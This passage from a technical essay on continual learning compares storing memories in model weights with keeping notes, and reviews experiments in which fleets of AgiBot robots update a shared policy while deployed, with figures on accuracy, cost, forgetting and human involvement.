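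Mirtaheri and colleagues also let the agent try each task 16 times at once, which a deployed agent can't do. GRPO depends on these repeated attempts, but they also help the transcript method. If the agent succeeds at a task 10% of the time, 16 attempts will include at least one success 81% of the time. With one attempt per task, the agent could still save its transcripts, but it would have fewer good ones to choose from.

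*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) suggests that the answer depends on what has changed. It found that prompt-rewriting methods adapt quickly to a new stage but do worse on later ones. Online reinforcement learning was best at absorbing changed facts, though noisy rewards disrupted it.

### What it costs to remember facts in weights

Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Remember*, measured accuracy and cost on a simpler task, remembering what users have said. They gave each of eight simulated users a LoRA adapter and trained it after every session by self-distillation, in which only the teacher could read notes on recent sessions. They asked 1,438 questions, each right after the session that made it answerable.

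| Where the memory is | Correct answers (%) | GPU-hours to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, self-distillation | 59.9 | 1.0 |
| Weights, ordinary imitation | 36.9 | – |
| All notes in context | 51.9 | 22.5 |
| Full conversations in context | 51.3 | 23.4 |
| Notes, fetching only the most relevant | 47.8 | 0.9 |

(The GPU-hours also include repeats of the questions in later sessions.)

Updating the weights gave the most accurate answers here, but its lead over the best text method shrank from 8.0 points to 1.2 when the researchers used a model with 27 billion weights. On a second benchmark, LoCoMo, updating the weights scored 46.9% and keeping notes scored 46.4%.

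The memories in the weights also faded. When Fang and colleagues repeated the questions 80 sessions later, accuracy from the weights had fallen from 59.9% to 32.4%, while accuracy from fetched notes had fallen only from 47.8% to 40.1%. Fetching notes became the more accurate method after roughly 20 sessions. Replaying old answers preserved some of the older memories, but it also taught the model outdated facts, such as a previous address.

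Training took far more computation than writing notes. Fang and colleagues calculate that training uses fewer total tokens than reading all the notes every time once the model has answered about 600 questions. It takes on the order of 100,000 questions to use fewer tokens than fetching a few relevant notes. These figures exclude the distillation itself. Training may never save GPU time over fetching notes, because answering from the weights was no faster.

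A model that stores memories in its weights also can't search them to check whether something is missing. When asked about a salary the user had never mentioned, it sometimes invented one. Removing examples of saying "I don't know" from its training reduced its accuracy on such questions from 88% to 1%.

Using both kinds of memory gave the best accuracy, 66.1%. The model answered from its weights, a checker compared the answer with the notes, and if the notes didn't support it, the original model answered again from them. This procedure replaced 62% of the answers, so most of the final ones came from the notes.

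Fang and colleagues found that when they used the latest version of the student as the next session's teacher, errors accumulated and accuracy collapsed in the later sessions. Accuracy was about 14 points higher when they kept the original model as the teacher. The Microsoft method replaces its teacher with the latest model every round, so the same problem may appear if it runs for more than a few rounds.

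### Undoing what an agent has learned

A false fact is much harder to remove from weights than from notes. An operator can restore an earlier version of a user's adapter, but if the mistake entered in session 40 and nobody noticed until session 100, that means losing 60 sessions of training or repeating them. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most deployed agents use stores that people can inspect, partly because weights are costly to update, hard to audit, and hard to delete facts from. Another survey, *Learning to Remember* (2026), also describes memory in weights as efficient to use but harder to edit safely.

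Notes can still go wrong if a model manages them. In one comparison from *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4-Mini scored 18 without memory, 47 with summaries of all its past attempts, and 40 when a language model decided which summaries to keep as they came in. Two other models also did better when nothing was deleted. An operator who keeps the original transcripts can at least rebuild the notes.

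### Does learning cost more in a general model?

In *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, O'Neill and Partridge (2026) argue that "the cost of continual learning scales with generality". They work at Baseten, which sells infrastructure for running AI models and would benefit if customers needed thousands of specialised ones.

O'Neill and Partridge start from the fact that different skills in a network share internal representations. If one part of the network changes how it represents danger, every part that relies on the old representation may stop working properly. A model that handles only insurance claims has few such connections to maintain, but one that knows medicine, law and Mandarin has many, and any update might break one of them. They conclude that companies will use many narrow models that learn separately and call on one another.

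This fits some of the evidence on forgetting, such as the robots that kept closely related skills while image models lost unrelated ones. But O'Neill and Partridge support their argument mainly with comparisons to the brain, and give no measurements for their claim that the burden grows faster than the range of skills. Sharing one model can also help. In OpenClaw-RL, one model learned three users' tastes in fewer sessions than three separate models did, though the users' tasks were closely connected.

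They are more persuasive about what remains difficult even for a specialist. They consider continual learning essentially solved for a fixed task with plenty of examples, such as summarising documents, because a company can retrain the model when the data changes. But an employee may hear an instruction once and have to follow it for years. A note can store the instruction immediately, while weight updates have needed more repetition. CLaaS used up to 50 updates' worth of replay, and OpenClaw-RL took 10 to 15 sessions to learn a matter of style.

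## A fleet of robots that learns while working

Robots gather experience slowly because each attempt at a physical task takes time, but robots that share a policy can pool what they learn. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning while Deploying* with 16 two-armed robots from the Chinese company AgiBot, where most of the researchers work.

### One policy for eight tasks

Four of the robots did grocery work, restocking a shelf, a freezer and a cooler and moving misplaced items. The other 12 worked in groups of three, brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails or packing shoes into a box. These longer tasks took three to five minutes and had five to eight steps.

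All the robots run the same policy, which started as π0.5, a vision-language-action model that outputs movements in one-second chunks. Wang and colleagues first trained it to imitate 336.6 hours of human demonstrations. They then applied reinforcement learning to a fixed dataset of 652.5 hours, which combined those demonstrations with 128 hours of attempts by earlier policies and 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways to fail.

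After that, the live loop began.

1. Each robot attempts its task with the latest policy it has received. If the attempt is going wrong, a person can take control and correct it.
2. The robot uploads the recording, which carries a label for success or failure. The trainer can use it after a median of 41 seconds.
3. The trainer draws about half of each batch from the fixed store and half from the new attempts of all 16 robots, then updates the policy.
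4. After every 50 training steps, the trainer sends out new weights, which reach the robots in a median of 38 seconds. A robot switches to them between attempts.

The live stage lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of experience. It updated only the about 300 million weights in the part of the policy that generates movements, and left the part that processes images and language frozen.

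### From mixed recordings to better movements

The reward is 1 if an attempt ends in success and 0 otherwise. To learn which movements helped, Wang and colleagues train a critic $Q(s,a)$, a network that predicts the reward still to come if the robot makes movement $a$ in situation $s$. Another network predicts how the critic's scores are distributed over the movements on record for a situation. The trainer adjusts $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

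$$y=r+\gamma^{30}\,q_\tau(s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward received during the one-second chunk and $s'$ is the situation at its end. The quantile $q_\tau(s')$ is the lowest score for which at least a fraction $\tau$ of the recorded movements in $s'$ score no higher. The discount $\gamma=0.9999$ applies at each time step, 30 times a second, so a guaranteed success four minutes away is worth $0.9999^{7200}\approx0.49$.

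Suppose half the recorded movements in $s'$ score 0.2, three-tenths score 0.5 and the rest score 0.8. Their average score is 0.41. The quantile is 0.5 with $\tau=0.52$, the average setting in the offline stage, and 0.8 with $\tau=0.85$. Setting $\tau$ high means assuming that the robot will go on to act like the best recorded examples, but it doesn't require guesses about movements nobody has tried. The method lowers $\tau$ when the scores are widely spread, because some of the high ones may be the critic's mistakes.

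When an attempt succeeds, these targets raise the value of its last second, then of the second before it, and so on back to the start. The offline stage used targets that spanned ten chunks on the longer tasks to speed this up. Wang and colleagues found long spans less effective in the live stage, possibly because such spans mix the robot's movements with a person's.

The critic then changes the policy. In principle, the improved policy follows the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty, with the critic's score $Q(s,a)$ as the reward, the policy that imitated the demonstrations, $\pi_\beta$, as the reference, and a penalty strength of 2. If one movement scores 0.9 and another 0.5, the odds of choosing the first over the second are multiplied by $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$. This shift is small, but a four-minute task involves about 240 such choices.

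The policy generates a movement by refining random noise in several steps, which makes the probability of any one movement hard to compute. An ordinary policy gradient needs that probability, so Wang and colleagues instead use Q-learning with adjoint matching. This method generates a movement with $\pi_\beta$, uses the critic to find which change to the finished movement would raise its score, and works backwards to find a correction for each refining step. The policy learns to make the corrected steps.

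### Sixty more hours of experience

The table gives average scores out of 1. In HG-DAgger, the policy imitates people's corrections. RECAP, from *π\*0.6* (2025) by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, labels recorded movements as better or worse than expected and trains a policy that produces the better kind when given that label.

| Method | Grocery tasks | Longer tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
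| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning while Deploying, before the live stage | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning while Deploying, after the live stage | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Most of the improvement from the live stage came on the longer tasks. The policy also completed them about 24 seconds faster than the one that only imitated demonstrations.

Wang and colleagues call 0.95 a success rate, but on the longer tasks it is an average over steps, with half credit for a step that needed a retry or had a small flaw. If every step were either right or wrong, independently of the others, a score of 0.91 would mean getting all seven steps of a task right in only about 52% of attempts. Imitation would manage this in 7% of attempts, so the improvement is still large.

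How the critic represents value mattered a great deal. When the researchers replaced the distribution of scores with a single number, the live stage raised the score on longer tasks only from 0.72 to 0.78. Adjusting $\tau$ to the situation mattered less. With a constant $\tau$, the offline average fell from 0.88 to 0.84, though three of the eight tasks scored higher.

The experiment doesn't show how much the frequent updates helped, because Wang and colleagues didn't compare them with collecting the same amount of data, 60 hours, with a frozen policy and training on it once. RECAP learned in two large batches of about 60 hours each, but it also used a different algorithm, so comparing against it wouldn't isolate the effect of the frequent updates.

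### Why the robots learn off-policy

In an eight-hour run, the 16 robots completed 1,604 attempts, or about 200 an hour. PipelineRL used 1,024 answers for one update of a language model. At that batch size, the fleet would need more than five hours per update, and the live stage would end before the first update. The simulated robots that hardly forgot earlier tasks made at least 5,120 attempts at each new task, which would take this fleet over 25 hours.

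Throwing away each recording after one update would therefore waste most of what the robots had learned. The critic lets the trainer reuse recordings because each one shows what a particular movement led to in a particular situation. That result stays true whether an old policy, a new policy or a person moved the arm, so the trainer doesn't need an importance ratio to correct for the difference.

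The drawback is that the policy learns from the critic's predictions instead of from what has just worked. It moves towards whatever the critic scores highly, and the critic can be wrong about movements that rarely appear in the recordings. New attempts reveal these errors only after robots have acted on them.

Old recordings can also make a situation look safer than it is. If a robot tips over a cup, a person rights it and the attempt succeeds, the recording still gets a reward of 1. The critic may then learn that a tipped cup matters little, which is true only when someone is there to help. Wang and colleagues didn't test for this or run an on-policy method on the same robots, so nobody knows how large the trade-off is in practice.

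### What a correction teaches

Human corrections address a weakness of ordinary imitation learning. A demonstrator rarely makes the robot's mistakes, so the demonstrations don't cover the situations those mistakes lead to, and one small error leads to another. With HG-DAgger, a person takes over when the robot is about to fail. The policy then learns from the person's actions in on-policy situations, meaning ones the policy itself reached.

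Such examples can improve a policy far more than extra demonstrations. Pan, Feng and colleagues tested this in *SOP* (2026), which describes the AgiBot system that Learning while Deploying builds on. On grocery tasks, 80 more hours of demonstrations raised a policy's success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of live practice with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Learning was also faster with more robots, as one robot took 174 minutes to reach 80% and four took 72.

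Corrections can make a policy worse if they come from too few robots. In one later experiment, a policy's success rate at assembling a stool fell from 63.3% to 1.7% after training on corrections from a single robot. When the corrections came from eight robots instead, it rose to 80.0%. The researchers suggest that the policy trained on one robot's corrections had adapted to that robot's surroundings and its operator's habits.

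Learning while Deploying stores corrections like any other movement, and the critic evaluates them by what happened next, so the method doesn't assume that every correction is good. This may explain why it did better than HG-DAgger on the tea task, where imitating corrections lowered the score from 0.64 to 0.60.

### Ninety-six robots without corrections

The stool experiment comes from *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a larger study that AgiBot, Tsinghua University and the company Infinigence AI published in October 2026. Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues used up to 96 robots, trained a separate policy for each of five tasks, and removed the need for corrections after the initial training.

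When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the attempt ended and finds the ten successful attempts with the most similar stretches. The model is trained to imitate the fleet's successful movements, and it trains on these matching stretches more often than on the rest. A failure on one robot can therefore lead the model to practise more on what another robot did well.

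The hardest task was packing a phone, its charger and other items into a box. The initial policy succeeded in 79.2% of attempts. Yu and colleagues tested each trained policy 120 times on two robots that had not collected any training data:

| Robots in the fleet | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success after training (%) | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

For comparison, people controlling the robots remotely succeeded 75.0% of the time. Training with four or eight robots made the policy worse than it was at the start. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more data from that of more varied data.

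The choice of successes to imitate was crucial. With 16 robots, drawing on all successes equally gave only 64.2%, which is also below the starting point. A lemma in the same paper shows that imitating the current policy's successes moves the weights in the direction that raises its success rate, but it applies to a very small update on fresh data. It doesn't cover this training, in which the trainer made many updates from recordings by a succession of older policies.

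Sending out new weights more often didn't always help either. With 16 robots, the success rate was 86.7% when the fleet received new weights every 500 training steps and 75.0% when it received them every 100. When it received them every 1,500 steps, the rate was 80.0%, which is too close to 86.7% to rule out chance.

### The people around the robots

The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch. The fleet completed 9,834 attempts, about 24 a minute, and operators had to label each one and reset the scene. Robot faults took up only 1.3% of the working time.

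Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated some of this work in *Find Something You Can't Do*. They gave one robot arm eight tasks in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. A vision-language model picks a task that is possible from the current state of the table, then compares photographs from before and after to judge whether it worked. In a test on 100 pairs of photographs, the chosen model's judgments all matched those of human judges. Over five runs, average success rose from 55% to 71.9%.

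A person still had to rearrange the objects 30 times in a representative six-hour run, usually because the arm had dropped something awkwardly. At that rate, a fleet of 96 robots would need help eight times a minute. The method also depends on tasks that undo one another, so it doesn't suit tasks that can't be reversed, such as brewing tea.

| Work | Learning while Deploying | 96-robot fleet | Single arm |
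|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting movements | People | Nobody, after initial training | Nobody |
| Labelling success | Not stated | People | A model |
| Resetting the scene | Not counted | People | People, in 30 of 456 attempts |
| Approving new weights | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

Wang and colleagues don't report how often people intervened. *SOP* excludes resets from its figures for how much work the robots completed, so those figures overstate what the robots could do unattended. Newer methods still involve people. In *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (November 2026), an operator judges whether each trial succeeded, and some of the methods tested rely on an operator to step in before a failure.

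None of the three systems tests new weights before the robots start using them. That is tolerable while an operator stands nearby, but in a customer's kitchen the first sign of a bad update might be a broken glass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safety.

### A few hours on a fixed list of tasks

Learning while Deploying ran the whole loop, repeatedly sending new weights to the robots as they worked. But it ran for four hours on eight tasks that the policy had already practised in the offline stage. The robots kept doing all eight tasks throughout, so the experiment can't show whether the policy would keep a skill after the robots stopped using it, or whether it could learn a new task.

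Parts of the method also suit a training run with a planned end. The learning rate declines on a schedule during training. The policy formula always starts from the same imitation policy, which limits drift but would hold back a robot whose work had changed greatly since the demonstrations. AgiBot's announcement of the research, *Learning while Deploying* (2026), presents continual learning across homes, shops and factories as a future possibility.

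The 96-robot study doesn't change this conclusion much, because each training run took only seven to eight hours. Yu and colleagues leave longer deployments and broader sets of tasks to future work.

A longer run would also require deciding which data to keep. Sixteen robots working eight hours a day would record more than the original 652.5 hours within six days. If half of every batch still came from the original store, each new hour would get a smaller share of the training as new data accumulated. The 96-robot system instead drops old successes as new ones arrive, which keeps its data recent but could delete the only examples of a rare job.
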